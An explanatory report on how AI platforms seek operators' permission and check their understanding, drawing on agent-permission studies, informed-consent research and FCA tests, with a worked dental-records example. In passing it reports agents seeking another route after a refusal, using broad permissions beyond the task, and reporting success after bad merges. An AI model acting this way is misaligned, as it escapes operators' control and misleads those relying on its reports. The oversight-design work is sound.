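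The main reason is that people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. An "ask" rule doesn't block anything itself, even though it looks cautious. It puts off the decision until the agent makes its request, and people then usually said yes. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 at the time, and the other 15 went through automatically under an "allow" rule.

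Choosing "ask" was reasonable because people couldn't know in advance that every attempt to read private information that day would be overreach. A "never" rule would have stopped all of those attempts without blocking any needed access. "Never" rules for other actions blocked eleven that the tasks required.

The reason people with rules approved more of what they saw is less clear. Part of it may be that those most opposed to a kind of action chose "never" and so received no prompt about it, leaving more permissive people to answer. But this can't explain the whole difference. Nineteen of the 31 people whose rules led to a prompt about a $25 airport lounge pass approved it. Even if the other four people in the group had been asked and had all refused, the rate would have been 54 per cent, against 32 per cent among those who decided on every action. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel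 that they had already dealt with the risk, but this can't be tested with Yan's data.

In the second design, the model only sorted the requests, and a person decided every case of overreach. Cutting the prompts from eighteen to ten did not improve decisions, though eighteen prompts in about eleven minutes may be too few to tire anyone. Claude Code's check, by contrast, can refuse an action itself. The advantage in Anthropic's experiment came from taking the decision away from the person, and merely showing people fewer prompts may not help as much.

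Standing rules can still work if they are specific. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes how a broad rule can fail. A user asks an agent to find prices in a sales folder and, tired of the permission prompts, chooses "always allow" for file search. The permission covers every use of the search tool, so the agent can later search the user's entire home directory without asking.

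Their system offers narrower choices, such as searching only that folder, and asks again when the agent goes beyond them. In a test on 50 real sessions, it detected 278 of the 291 times an agent crossed such a limit. The sixteen people who tried it chose lasting permissions with limits 3.5 times as often as they chose unlimited lasting ones in the ordinary version. These choices show the preferences of a small group and don't establish that the limits reduced harm.

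A platform might also infer rules from what the operator has approved before. Yan suggests that if someone keeps approving messages to the same recipient, the system could propose a rule for that recipient and let the user confirm it. But the software workers in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, so repeated approval may reflect habit or a deadline rather than growing trust. A rule based on such approvals would make the habit permanent. At a minimum, the system should wait to propose a rule until the operator isn't in the middle of a job, and it should spell out what the agent could then do without asking.

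Permissions also tend to accumulate. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), by Wang, Li and Tian, describes this as a drift in which permissions only expand. They propose that systems tell users when their "always allow" choices have added up to something substantial, and make it easy to take permissions back. Only six of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

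Automated review can wrongly infer that a user has agreed to a dangerous action. When Anthropic's engineers examined the dangerous actions their check had missed, they found that in most cases it had identified the danger but made this mistake. For example, a user who says "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A dental manager who says "merge the duplicates" may not have agreed to lose the old accounts. A model can only infer what the manager meant, which the manager already knows.

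Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and those systems surely include a practice's patient records. In October 2026 it announced that automated review would become the default in most of its Claude apps. Many users of those apps are not programmers, but the published figures come only from Claude Code. The advice to review important changes makes sense for an operator who gets a few such requests a month, but one who gets a hundred a day will have trouble following it.

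Automated review also changes what an operator has agreed to. When a platform's model lets a deletion through, the operator never sees the request and has no chance to refuse it. Any responsibility they have must rest on an earlier choice, such as leaving the default setting on, which is a much weaker basis for saying that they accepted the particular risk than approving the deletion themselves.

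### Choosing the moment

All this evidence favours asking rarely, about things only the operator can answer, and at a time when they can find the answer. Wang, Li and Tian propose letting low-risk actions through and asking only about high-risk ones. But if an action is dangerous in nearly every case, the platform should block it rather than ask, since most people will say yes.

For the dental practice, the platform could have the agent show the manager a plan before changing anything. The agent would report that it has found four hundred pairs, that 390 match on every detail, that it is unsure about ten, and that it will keep all the notes and the old accounts. The manager can discuss the plan with a dentist over lunch. Users of Claude Code often push back at this stage, when objecting is easier than interrupting work already under way. One approval again covers hundreds of merges, but this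 time the practice can reverse them.

That leaves ten questions like the one about the Murphys. Asking them one after another would be convenient for the platform, but by the eighth the manager may be clicking the button without reading. It would be better to ask each question when somebody can settle it, which for Mr Murphy is when he next phones or comes in. The receptionist can then ask whether he has a twin, and both charts carry the allergy warning until he answers. The questions would arrive days or weeks apart, and the app store experiment found that people heeded warnings better after a day or more without one. But a busy front desk is a bad place to read 150 words, so the prompt would need a shorter form there, and some pairs would stay unresolved for months.

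The platform also has to decide how long a refusal lasts. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route when a person refuses permission. If each new route produces a new prompt, an operator who says no gets more interruptions than one who says yes, and many will eventually give in. A refusal should cover the result as well as the command, so that an agent refused permission to delete an account can't ask to empty it instead.

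Health advice raises the same problem in a different form, because chatbots usually answer without asking permission. Most show a permanent line saying that AI can make mistakes, but people stop noticing warnings that never change. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) describes a more specific warning, delivered by a browser extension that has a second model, normally from a different company, check each reply. If the second model finds a problem, such as a user relying on the chatbot for medical judgement, a small label appears below the reply, and clicking it opens an explanation.

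Forty-five frequent chatbot users had the extension for two weeks. Nearly all of them reported being more aware of the risks, but Elangovan and colleagues found no clear change in how they used chatbots. The researchers made the label easy to ignore so that it wouldn't interrupt anyone, and people may also have become more careful in ways that two weeks of chat records don't show.

A label below the answer also comes late, because someone who asks whether to stop a blood thinner may act on the first sentence of the reply. That sentence must therefore be the advice not to stop it and to phone the practice. An interruption like this can be blunt, as long as the same person doesn't get one every time they ask about a headache.

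## What medicine found when it tested understanding

A platform that words its question well and asks it at a good moment still doesn't know whether the operator understood it. The best evidence on how often people understand comes from medicine. Doctors need a patient's consent before an operation and usually explain it face to face. Researchers have been testing what patients understand from these explanations since around 1980. Patients have a strong reason to listen, because the operation is on their own body. If many of them still misunderstand, an office manager reading a screen between two phone calls probably won't do better.

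Courts used to let doctors largely decide how much to tell patients. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit asked instead what a reasonable patient would need to know. Judge Robinson wrote that deciding where a patient's interests lie is "the prerogative of the patient, not the physician". The UK Supreme Court reached a similar position in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). The patient had diabetes, which made it more likely that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth, and her son was born with serious injuries. The lower Scottish court had focused on the fairly small risk of grave harm, but the Supreme Court held that the doctor should have told her about the substantial risk of stuck shoulders.

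According to the press summary from The National Archives (2015), a risk matters if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. A doctor can't determine this from percentages alone and has to talk with the patient. An acknowledgement dialog doesn't allow this kind of conversation, because the operator can't ask questions.

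These rulings govern what doctors must do, but they don't establish how much patients understand afterwards. Researchers have studied that most closely in clinical trials, where people agree to take part in an experiment on a treatment.

### What trial participants understood

Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 studies covering 135 groups of people. Most were patients, and in about a quarter of the groups parents or guardians had decided for a child. The table gives eight of the thirteen aspects of understanding they examined. Randomisation means that chance decides which treatment a participant gets, and a placebo is a dummy treatment.

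| What participants had to know | Share who knew it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They could leave the study at any time | 75.8% | 70.6 to 80.3 |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8 to 79.8 |
| The possible benefits | 74.0% | 65.0 to 81.3 |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4 to 75.4 |
| Other treatment was available if they left | 64.1% | 53.7 to 73.4 |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% | 43.3 to 65.0 |
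| What a placebo is | 53.3% | 38.4 to 67.6 |
| What randomisation is | 52.1% | 41.3 to 62.7 |

About one participant in four did not know they could leave the trial. The argument from consent requires a real option to refuse, and an option is of little use to someone who doesn't know about it. Participants understood least about how a trial works. Many who knew their rights did not understand that their treatment would be chosen at random.

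The scores depend partly on how researchers asked. Two thirds of participants knew about the risks, but only a little over half could name one. Naming a risk requires people to recall it, while they may only need to recognise it in a multiple-choice question. Tam and colleagues found that people scored lower on several items, including the purpose of the study and the freedom to withdraw, when they had to answer in their own words. They suspect that questions with ready-made answers overstate understanding. Someone guessing on a yes-or-no question will be right about half the time. Fewer participants could name a risk when more time had passed since the explanation, so some of the low scores reflect forgetting.

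Tam and colleagues found no improvement on any item over thirty years, despite new international guidelines and many attempts to improve consent. They suggest that understanding may have reached its ceiling, which is hard to reconcile with trials in which better explanations raised it. They also suggest that trials may have become more complicated, that researchers may not have tried hard enough, or that the data may have been too sparse to show a modest gain.

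A 2024 paper in PLOS One, presented as an updated meta-analysis on the same subject, gives newer figures, but it is not reliable evidence because the journal's editors retracted it in June 2025. *Retraction* (2025) cites concerns about manipulation of the publication process, which put the validity and origin of the results in doubt. The paper's authors either did not respond directly or could not be reached. The figures may keep circulating, since *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) still lists the paper among its references.

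### Feeling informed and being informed

An "I understand" button records, at best, what a person thinks of their own understanding. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies that tested patients' understanding with a questionnaire, and excluded studies that only asked patients whether they felt informed. Between 10 and 96 per cent of participants understood randomisation, depending on the study. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, only 7 per cent knew about the side effects, and 85 per cent of urban participants but 21 per cent of rural ones knew that taking part was voluntary. The studies used different questions and very different participants, so no single percentage can predict how well a new group will understand.

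One of the 14 compared self-assessment with a test. Among 105 rheumatology patients in Argentina, 51.4 per cent rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3 per cent scored high on the test. Most of the patients said they had read the whole consent form. In an Italian study, people with multiple sclerosis could look up the answers in the form during the test. Their scores on questions about the benefits ranged from about 35 to 97 per cent, depending on whether they found the right passage.

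Emanuel and colleagues found a similar gap in their own trial, which is closer to software than most of this research because it took place online. They asked 334 American adults to imagine being patients considering a study of a stroke drug. Each person read one of three consent forms, chosen at random, and then answered 14 questions without looking back at it. One group read the original form, which a drug company had used in a real trial. In that group, 93 per cent felt well informed or very well informed, but the average score was 66 per cent and only 31 per cent could name the drug's most common risk.

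People may also sign because it is expected. In *Participants' Comprehension of the Informed Consent in an Epidemiological Study*, people who had taken part in dementia research described consent as a customary procedure with no alternative and felt compelled to sign without asking questions. In a Canadian study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, one in ten participants admitted they had been afraid to ask questions.

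Understanding is probably no better in ordinary medical care. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska expect it to be lower there, because researchers are likely to explain a trial more thoroughly than a doctor explains a routine treatment. An older review, *Informed consent* (2009), found that patients had an adequate grasp of the risks in 5 of 14 studies of surgery, against 8 of 16 studies of clinical research. The comparison is rough because the studies defined "adequate" differently.

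### What raised comprehension

Some ways of explaining work better than others. In *Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent* (2020), Glaser, Nouri and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that compared the usual consent procedure for an operation or other treatment with an improved one, testing 60 improvements in all. Some studies used teach-back, which means asking patients to restate the explanation in their own words and correcting any mistakes. Others gave patients a short test and then went over their mistakes.

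| Kind of improvement | Improvements that raised comprehension |
|---|---|
| Leaflets and simpler forms | 6 of 14 |
| Videos, pictures and models | 15 of 27 |
| Several kinds combined | 2 of 3 |
| Interactive programs on a computer, tablet or phone | 11 of 13 |
| Conversation followed by a test or teach-back | 3 of 3 |

Five of the interactive programs also tested patients and gave feedback. These five and the three conversations all checked patients' understanding and responded to the result, and all eight improved it. Of the 43 interventions that involved no interaction, 23 improved understanding. The five programs are the most relevant to AI platforms because they suggest that software can do some of the correcting.

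This evidence is weaker than the perfect score suggests. Glaser and colleagues judged 44 per cent of the studies to be at high risk of bias and none to be at low risk. Often the patients, or the people who marked their answers, knew who had received the improved explanation. In 81 per cent of the studies, researchers measured understanding with an unvalidated test. The studies were too different to combine into an average effect, so the table shows how many succeeded but not by how much. The pattern was similar in the less biased studies, which is some reassurance.

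One of the three conversation studies suggests that diagrams may work about as well as teach-back. All the patients, who were about to have spinal injections, heard the standard explanation. One group then had to repeat twelve key points without a mistake (teach-back), and another looked at diagrams of the same points. On a ten-point scale, patients scored 5.5 with the standard explanation alone, 7.4 with teach-back and 7.3 with diagrams. The teach-back score is probably a little inflated, because repeating the points also rehearsed many of the answers. But teach-back, unlike diagrams, lets the doctor hear mistakes while there is time to correct them.

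Gains can also fade. In a trial with women about to have a hysterectomy, a ten-minute video improved scores immediately, but six weeks later both groups' scores had returned to their starting levels. Written material did not raise comprehension in any of the four studies that used it to replace all or part of the usual procedure. Two interactive programs used as replacements did raise it, which is more encouraging for a platform that has no staff to hold a conversation.

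Shortening an explanation helps only up to a point. In the trial by Emanuel and colleagues, the original form had about 7,100 words, at a reading level just below that of a sixteen- or seventeen-year-old. They wrote a version of about 3,900 words in plainer language, with tables and a timeline, and another of about 1,400 words that followed a template proposed by the US Food and Drug Administration. Readers of the middle version answered 79.3 per cent of the questions correctly, against 69.3 per cent for the shortest and 65.7 per cent for the original. The two new versions were about equally easy to read, so the shortest probably scored lower because of what it left out. Nobody in this trial faced a real decision, and timers on each page encouraged people to read, so scores in practice may be lower. The middle version did not narrow the gap between more and less educated readers.

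Researchers have no agreed way to measure understanding. Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*, reviewed 148 studies and found that researchers who set out to test "understanding" variously tested memory, satisfaction, attitudes or knowledge. Only three instruments met high standards of measurement. Researchers had validated one mainly with people of low literacy in a single country, and another with actors acting out consent conversations. The third takes a researcher 56 minutes to apply to a recording. The most widely used questionnaire takes about seven minutes, but Faisal and colleagues rated the evidence for its quality as low.

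The timing of the tests is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to protect the people being tested. Only 12 of the 148 studies tested people before they consented, when a wrong answer could still lead to a better explanation, so most of what medicine knows about misunderstanding comes from people who had already agreed.

Of the studies that Glaser and colleagues reviewed, 85 per cent tested whether patients knew the risks, but only 31 per cent tested whether they knew the alternatives. Glaser and colleagues read this as a sign that hospitals care more about malpractice claims than about patients' choices. A platform could easily do the same by checking whether the manager knows that records can disappear, but not whether the manager knows that the agent could work on a copy.

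### The therapeutic misconception

A person can remember every risk on a form and still misunderstand what they are agreeing to. In 1982 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and colleagues interviewed psychiatric patients who had joined research studies and found that some did not appreciate the difference between research and treatment. They called this the therapeutic misconception, as Henderson, Churchill and colleagues recount in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (2007).

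A doctor treating a patient chooses what seems best for that patient. In a trial, chance may choose the treatment, fixed rules may limit the dose, and a participant may have extra scans or biopsies only because the researchers need the data. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* describes people who believe the researchers will tailor the treatment to their needs, or who don't realise the trial exists to produce knowledge. Someone with this belief will misread even accurate information. For example, side effects sound milder to readers who assume a doctor has already weighed them up for them.

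In the studies that Tam and colleagues combined, 62.4 per cent of participants were free of the misconception, so more than a third had it. That figure is uncertain because researchers have never agreed on a definition, as Henderson and colleagues complained in 2007. Tam and colleagues counted people as having the misconception only if they did not realise that the treatment might not work, which is narrower than confusing research with care.

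*Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* describes Horng and Grady's distinction between therapeutic misconception and therapeutic misestimation. A person with the misconception is wrong about the kind of thing they have joined, which Horng and Grady consider always an ethical problem. A person with a misestimation knows they are in a trial but badly misjudges the odds of benefit or harm. How much a misestimation matters depends on its size and on who makes it. A violinist who greatly underestimates the chance of nerve damage in the fingertips has made a more serious mistake than most people would by getting the same number wrong.

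A person can make one of the two errors without making the other. *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not* tested 80 men who had decided whether to join a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for prostate cancer. More than 80 per cent knew about the randomisation and that the aim was to improve treatment for future patients. Fewer than half answered correctly about the risks of the trial or about its unproven nature.

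Operators of AI systems could make either error. The dental manager might think that one merge in ten thousand goes wrong when the real figure is one in fifty, and a number on the screen could correct that. But a number would not help if the manager thought of the whole job as tidying up, when the agent is in fact deciding which medical facts the dentist will see. The usual warning that AI can make mistakes has the same limitation. Someone who asks a chatbot about a blood thinner may learn from the warning that the answer could be wrong, but still take the reply for advice from something that knows their case, as the dentist's receptionist would if they phoned. A warning that "Nobody who knows your dose or your history has seen this question" would address the second error. This is an argument by analogy, and the medical percentages don't show how many operators make either mistake.

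### What carries over to AI systems

A platform has to test operators to know whether they understand a risk. The medical results suggest that it should test them before the agent starts work, require more than recognizing the right answer, and correct any mistakes it finds. But AI use differs from medicine in ways that make medicine's methods harder to copy and its failures more worrying.

A clinician remains responsible for the patient's care after consent. A patient who agrees to an operation accepts that it may go badly even if done carefully, but does not excuse careless surgery. In the D.C. Circuit's *Henderson v. Milobsky* (1978), a man who suffered abnormal sensation after dental treatment claimed both that the defendant had not told him of the risk and that the treatment itself was negligent. The trial judge rejected both claims, and the appeals court considered each in turn. A platform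 that treats a click as an answer to both kinds of complaint is claiming more protection than a signed consent form gives a surgeon.

This continuing duty also often limits the damage a patient's misunderstanding does. A patient who has forgotten the risks by the time of the operation has lost something important, a real choice, but the surgeon does not rely on the patient to notice a bleeding artery. The dental platform relies on the manager to catch bad merges, and no one else is assigned to do so. A manager who has misunderstood which merges are dangerous will miss a bad one. An operator therefore needs to understand more than a patient does, and to remember it for as long as the agent has access to the records.

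Patients normally consent to risks to themselves. Parents who enrol a child in a trial are an exception, but they have legal authority to decide for the child, and an ethics committee reviews the trial first. The dental manager has no such authority over patients, so even a perfect score on a test of understanding could not replace Mr Murphy's consent.

In the three conversation studies that Glaser and colleagues reviewed, checking and correcting patients' understanding took an average of 2.3, 2.6 and 21 minutes longer per patient than the usual procedure. That is little extra time before an operation, which most people have only a few times in their lives. But an operator who answers a hundred permission prompts a day would need about four hours a day for teach-back, even at the fastest of these rates. The ten doubtful pairs at the dental practice would take about 25 minutes in all, which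 is possible but probably more than a receptionist would put up with. Two or three minutes is little time for the single decision to give an agent write access to the patient database, because all the later decisions depend on it.

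## Building a comprehension check for an AI platform

The manager gives the agent write access to the patient database only once, so it is reasonable for the platform to spend ten minutes checking that the manager understands what this allows. The result has to affect what the agent may do, because otherwise the check is only a longer warning. Regulators already make people pass tests before they fly a drone or buy certain investments. One of these tests is almost impossible to fail, but a platform can learn from both.

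### The drone test and the investment test

In the United States, anyone who flies a drone, or unmanned aircraft system (UAS), for fun must pass a safety test and show the certificate to law enforcement officers on request. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the test, and colleges, clubs and companies offer it online for free. According to the FAA's *The Recreational UAS Safety Test (TRUST)*, flyers can correct their wrong answers until they score 100 per cent, and then they receive the certificate. One provider, UAV Coach, offers unlimited attempts and estimates that the whole process takes about 30 minutes, according to its page *Take The Recreational UAS Safety Test (TRUST)*.

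Anyone who keeps going will pass TRUST, so the certificate shows only that they went through the material and eventually picked every right answer. That may be a sensible way to show hundreds of thousands of hobbyists a short list of rules. But people who fly under Part 107, the rules that cover commercial work, must take an exam at a designated testing centre unless they have a current pilot's certificate, according to the FAA's *UAS Pilot Testing, Certification and Responsibilities*. The FAA's description of TRUST gives no figures on whether people who pass it know more or fly more safely.

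The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) uses its test to keep some people out. Its rules took effect in 2023 for high-risk investments such as peer-to-peer loans, and later that year for crypto. The FCA's *Strengthening our financial promotion rules for high-risk investments* (2022) cites a survey in which 45 per cent of new investors who choose their own investments did not see losing some money as a potential risk. Before a new customer can take up a direct offer, the firm has to do four things:

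- show a risk warning that addresses the customer by name
- have the customer sign a declaration about their finances or experience (ordinary customers agree to put no more than 10 per cent of their net assets into such investments)
- wait at least 24 hours between the customer's request to see the offer and showing it
- test whether the customer has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks

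The firm must not sell to a customer who fails the test. Each new attempt must use different questions, and from the second failure onwards the customer must wait at least 24 hours before trying again.

The evidence that these tests work is thin. The FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024) reviewed how a sample of crypto firms built and ran their tests, and found many of the tests poor. It did not measure whether customers who passed understood more or lost less. FCA (2026) reported that some firms had even let customers go ahead after failing, and turned its list of test topics from guidance into a rule. About one in six respondents objected that a compulsory list would turn the test into a box-ticking exercise.

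Consumer advocates think the rules require too little of firms. The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2026), which advises the FCA, complained that firms didn't have to show that customers had understood the explanations. It asked for compulsory comprehension checks and for firms to publish the results every year. Which?, a consumer organisation, also says evidence suggests that the tests for high-risk products are not robust enough.

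A platform could borrow the FCA's structure and avoid the mistakes its review found. That would take seven steps: listing what the operator must understand, writing questions, setting a pass mark, deciding what happens when an operator fails, testing behaviour, retesting and keeping records. Only behaviour testing has direct support from experiments with people using AI. The other steps rest on analogy with investing and medicine.

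### Listing what this operator must understand

The list depends on the permission as well as the person. The EU's AI Act will require organisations to have competent people oversee the high-risk systems they use, but someone competent to approve a text message may not be competent to approve a merge.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that something needs doing. The platform can therefore keep the list short by including only items for which it can name what the manager would do with the knowledge. It should include "The agent may report success after a bad merge", which gives the manager a reason to take a patient's complaint seriously, but leave out "Language models sometimes invent facts", which leads to no particular action at the front desk.

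After the design changes described earlier, the manager needs to know five things:

1. Two accounts that look alike may belong to two people, and a dentist could then treat one using the other's history.
2. Keeping both charts is the safe choice when nobody is sure.
3. The manager can separate merged charts until a dentist confirms them, but has to sort later entries by hand and can't undo a treatment.
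4. The agent's own report does not prove that the merges are right.
5. If a chart looks wrong, the manager should pause the agent and tell the dentist before the patient's next appointment.

The list leaves out database commands and backups because the platform handles both itself. A dentist and a receptionist should help write it, since the engineers may not know how the practice uses a chart.

Passing this test should not unlock anything else, such as sending messages to patients. The FCA found that most firms let customers buy specific crypto products that the test had not shown to be appropriate for them. One firm did better by running two tests, each giving access to one type of asset.

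### Writing the questions

The FCA's review describes several ways that tests gave the answer away. Some had clearly implausible options, while in others "all of the above" was correct wherever it appeared, or the correct answer was always much longer than the rest. Some questions included the information they should have tested. Some firms awarded points to customers who rated their own knowledge highly, which has the same weakness as an "I understand" button. The better tests had at least three plausible answers in a similar format.

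Scenario questions avoid some of these faults because they describe a situation from the operator's own work and ask what to do. Three for the dental practice might look like this:

> The agent asks whether Ana Silva and Ana M. Silva are the same patient. Their birth dates match but their addresses differ, and only one chart lists a latex allergy. Nobody at the desk knows her. What do you do?
>
> - Merge the charts, because the name and birth date match
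> - Keep both charts until someone has asked the patient
> - Merge the charts now, and separate them if she complains
> - Ask the agent how sure it is, and merge if it is sure

> You merged two charts on Monday. On Wednesday a receptionist added a note about a new medicine. On Thursday you learn that the charts belong to two people, so you separate them. What happens to Wednesday's note?
>
> - The program returns it to the right patient's chart
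> - The program deletes it along with the merged chart
> - You have to work out whose chart it belongs in
> - It stays in both charts until a dentist removes it

> The agent reports that it has finished and found no problems. An hour later a patient phones, puzzled by a reminder about a treatment she has never had. What do you do first?
>
> - Pause the agent and tell the patient's dentist
> - Ask the agent to check its work and report back
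> - Correct the reminder and let the agent carry on
> - Restore last night's backup of the whole database

The manager should keep both Ana Silvas' charts. Each wrong answer is a mistake a busy person could make: trusting a partial match, relying on the undo button, or treating the agent's confidence as evidence. The manager has to decide where Wednesday's note belongs, because the program can't determine which patient the receptionist meant. When the puzzled patient phones, the manager should first pause the agent and tell the patient's dentist. Restoring the backup would erase the whole day's entries for every patient, though a conscientious person might be tempted to do it.

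Before using the questions, the platform should try them on experienced receptionists and on people who have never seen the program. If the newcomers score as well as the receptionists, the wording gives the answers away. If the receptionists fail a question, it may be confusing or its official answer may be wrong.

People score higher when they only have to recognise an answer, so the platform could add one question that the manager answers in their own words, as in teach-back, and have a language model mark the answer. But the model could mark a fluent but wrong answer as correct, so somebody at the platform would have to check a sample of its marks.

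### Setting the pass mark

Some people will pass by luck. If an operator who knows nothing guesses at random on a five-question test with a pass mark of four, the chance of passing is 5g⁴(1 − g) + g⁵, where g is the chance of guessing one question correctly. The first term is the chance of getting exactly four right, and the second is the chance of getting all five.

With four options per question, g is 1/4 and a guesser's chance of passing is 16/1,024, or 1.6 per cent. With yes/no questions, g is 1/2 and the chance is 6/32, or 18.8 per cent. If the guesser may try three times, with fresh yes/no questions each time, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.8125³, or 46 per cent.

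How reliably a pass indicates understanding also depends on how many operators understood the risk in the first place. Suppose that half of 1,000 operators understand it and each has a 95 per cent chance of passing on any attempt, while the other half guess. With one attempt at a test offering four options per question, 475 of those who understand will pass, along with about eight guessers, so 98 per cent of those who pass understand the risk. With three attempts at a test of yes/no questions, nearly all 500 who understand will pass, but so will about 232 guessers, and the share of those who pass and understand the risk falls to 68 per cent.

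| Design (five questions, pass mark four) | Guessers who pass | Share of those passing who understand |
|---|---|---|
| Four options, one try | 1.6% | 98% |
| Three options, one try | 4.5% | 95% |
| Four options, three tries | 4.6% | 96% |
| Yes/no, one try | 18.8% | 84% |
| Yes/no, three tries | 46% | 68% |

If only one operator in ten understands the risk at the start, the figure in the top row falls from 98 to 87 per cent, and the figure in the bottom row falls from 68 to 19. Everyone can eventually pass a test like TRUST, so passing it doesn't separate those who understand from those who don't. Its certificate is evidence of understanding only if people learned what they didn't know by taking the test.

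Real operators don't guess at random. If the longest answer is always right, an operator who notices will do better than chance. One with a firm but mistaken belief may do worse, because a good wrong answer is written to attract them. If two of the four options are implausible, anyone who notices has only two left to choose from.

The table also leaves out a more common problem, an operator who understands nearly everything. A manager who knows four of the five things but thinks matching birthdays are enough to justify a merge will pass, and could then merge the two Ana Silvas. Requiring five out of five would prevent this but would be harsh. If the questions are equally hard, someone with a 95 per cent chance of scoring at least four gets each question right about 92 per cent of the time, and would get all five right only about 67 per cent of the time.

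A better solution is to include a key question that everyone must answer correctly, which the FCA lists as good practice. For the dental practice, this should be the question about the two Ana Silvas, because a mistake there can injure a patient. With a pass mark of four, adding the key question lowers the competent manager's chance of passing on the first try from 95 to about 89 per cent. A second try with fresh questions raises it to nearly 99 per cent. Managers who pass with one wrong answer should still see the correct answer. Most of the firms in the FCA's review told customers only whether they had passed or failed.

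Fresh questions have to cover the same topics. Some firms drew questions at random from a bank, so a customer might get two questions on one risk and none on another. Drawing one question from each topic prevents this. With five topics and three versions of each question, the platform would need fifteen questions for this permission.

### Deciding what a failure leads to

The FCA requires firms to refuse people who fail the check, which suits investing fairly well because a person who doesn't buy a cryptoasset usually loses little. Other responses may be better for an AI agent.

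| Response | What it would mean at the dental practice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower permission | The agent merges the 390 exact matches and leaves the ten doubtful pairs alone | Ten patients keep two charts each, with a warning on both |
| Supervised use | The manager answers, and a colleague confirms each merge before it happens | The colleague may approve by habit |
| Expert sign-off | A dentist or a specialist at the platform decides | It costs more, and the specialist doesn't know the patients |
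| Refusal | The agent gets no access | The duplicates remain, and the manager may turn to a less careful tool |

Narrower permission is probably the best default. It prevents the mistakes the manager seems likely to make without taking away the rest of the tool. The restriction can also match the question the manager got wrong. For example, a manager who misunderstands the undo button could still use the agent if each merge takes effect a day later. Supervised use makes sense in a practice with two people at the desk, especially if the colleague decides without seeing the manager's answer. Expert sign-off is justified where the remaining decisions need clinical judgement. The platform should refuse access only when no narrower permission would be safe.

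The platform also has to decide what to tell people who fail. Medical researchers found that correcting mistakes improves understanding. The FCA, however, doesn't want firms to point out which questions a customer got wrong, because the customer may just switch those answers next time. Several firms replied that people learn best from seeing their mistakes. The platform can meet both aims by explaining the misunderstanding and then testing the person with a new scenario. A manager who merged the two Ana Silvas would read why a matching birthday isn't enough, and then get a question about a father and son with the same name.

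Some people fail because they are in a hurry. Firms told the FCA that many customers skim the first test in irritation, which is one reason the FCA allows an immediate second try. Making the dental practice wait a day after a second failure would do almost no harm, since the duplicates have probably been there for years.

A pause may help even people who pass the check. The FCA had earlier made sellers of add-on insurance, a policy offered alongside another purchase, wait before completing the sale. Its evaluation found that shopping around more than doubled and that some customers decided not to buy. The FCA had also required extra information at the same time, so the pause may not explain the whole effect. It considers a pause before a purchase much more effective than a right to cancel afterwards, because people value things more once they own them. A platform could wait 24 hours after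 granting write access before letting the agent make its first change, and make the backup during that time. The wait would also give the manager a reason to tell an impatient owner that the job can't finish today.

### Testing behaviour, retesting and keeping records

Passing a quiz doesn't mean a person will act on the knowledge later, as the app store experiment showed. So the platform also has to test behaviour, by planting harmless requests among the real ones. Anthropic did this with its paid testers.

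At the dental practice, the platform could add an invented pair of patients to the doubtful pairs it shows the manager, with details that show they are two people. If the manager approved the merge, no records would change, and a message would explain what they had missed. The platform should tell managers beforehand that it sometimes does this, and should never put invented patients into the real database. It also needs to count refusals of legitimate merges, to distinguish good judgement from mere caution.

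A few planted requests reveal little about one person. A manager who approves half of all bad merges will refuse two planted ones a quarter of the time. But if 500 practices get two each, the platform can estimate to within three or four percentage points how often managers in general miss a bad merge, and so learn whether its prompt works. Real cases also show whether a manager was right, once a patient confirms whether both charts are theirs. Planted requests can measure attention, but a platform would have to test whether they also improve it.

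Patients in the hysterectomy trial lost what they had learned within six weeks, so one pass shouldn't count forever. The FCA makes customers renew their financial declarations after 12 months, which would be a long wait for someone who has to remember how an undo button works. Quizzing the manager every six weeks would be tiresome, though, so it makes more sense to retest after something relevant happens:

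- the operator asks for a wider permission
- an update changes what the agent does
- a different person starts using the account
- nobody has used the permission for several months
- the operator approves a planted request

A single question may be enough each time. The prompts should repeat the facts that matter, so the manager doesn't have to remember in November what a test covered in May.

The record should contain the version of each question, the first answer, any later answers, the correction shown, the permission that followed and the results of planted requests. The first answer matters most. Some crypto firms told customers who entered a disqualifying figure in their declaration what to enter to proceed, and their systems didn't record the original figure, so every customer looked eligible in the resulting record.

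Platforms should also use these records to improve their products. One firm in the FCA's review found misleading wording this way and changed it, but most firms couldn't say how they would use their data. If 40 per cent of managers get the question about Wednesday's note wrong, the fault is probably in the undo screen. Individual scores need some protection, because an employer could use them for purposes unrelated to the agent.

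### Objections

A test can exclude people for the wrong reasons. Long scenarios favour those who read quickly and are used to exams, and plainer wording did not narrow that gap in the stroke-drug trial. Short sentences, translations, an audio version and the option of answering by phone would help. The platform can also compare quiz results with behaviour. If people with less schooling fail the quiz more often but catch just as many planted requests, the quiz is measuring reading skill and the platform should rewrite it. Narrower permissions soften the effect of an unfair failure, but some people who would have managed well will still get a more limited tool. Lowering the standard for everyone, however, would put the extra risk on patients, who have no say in it.

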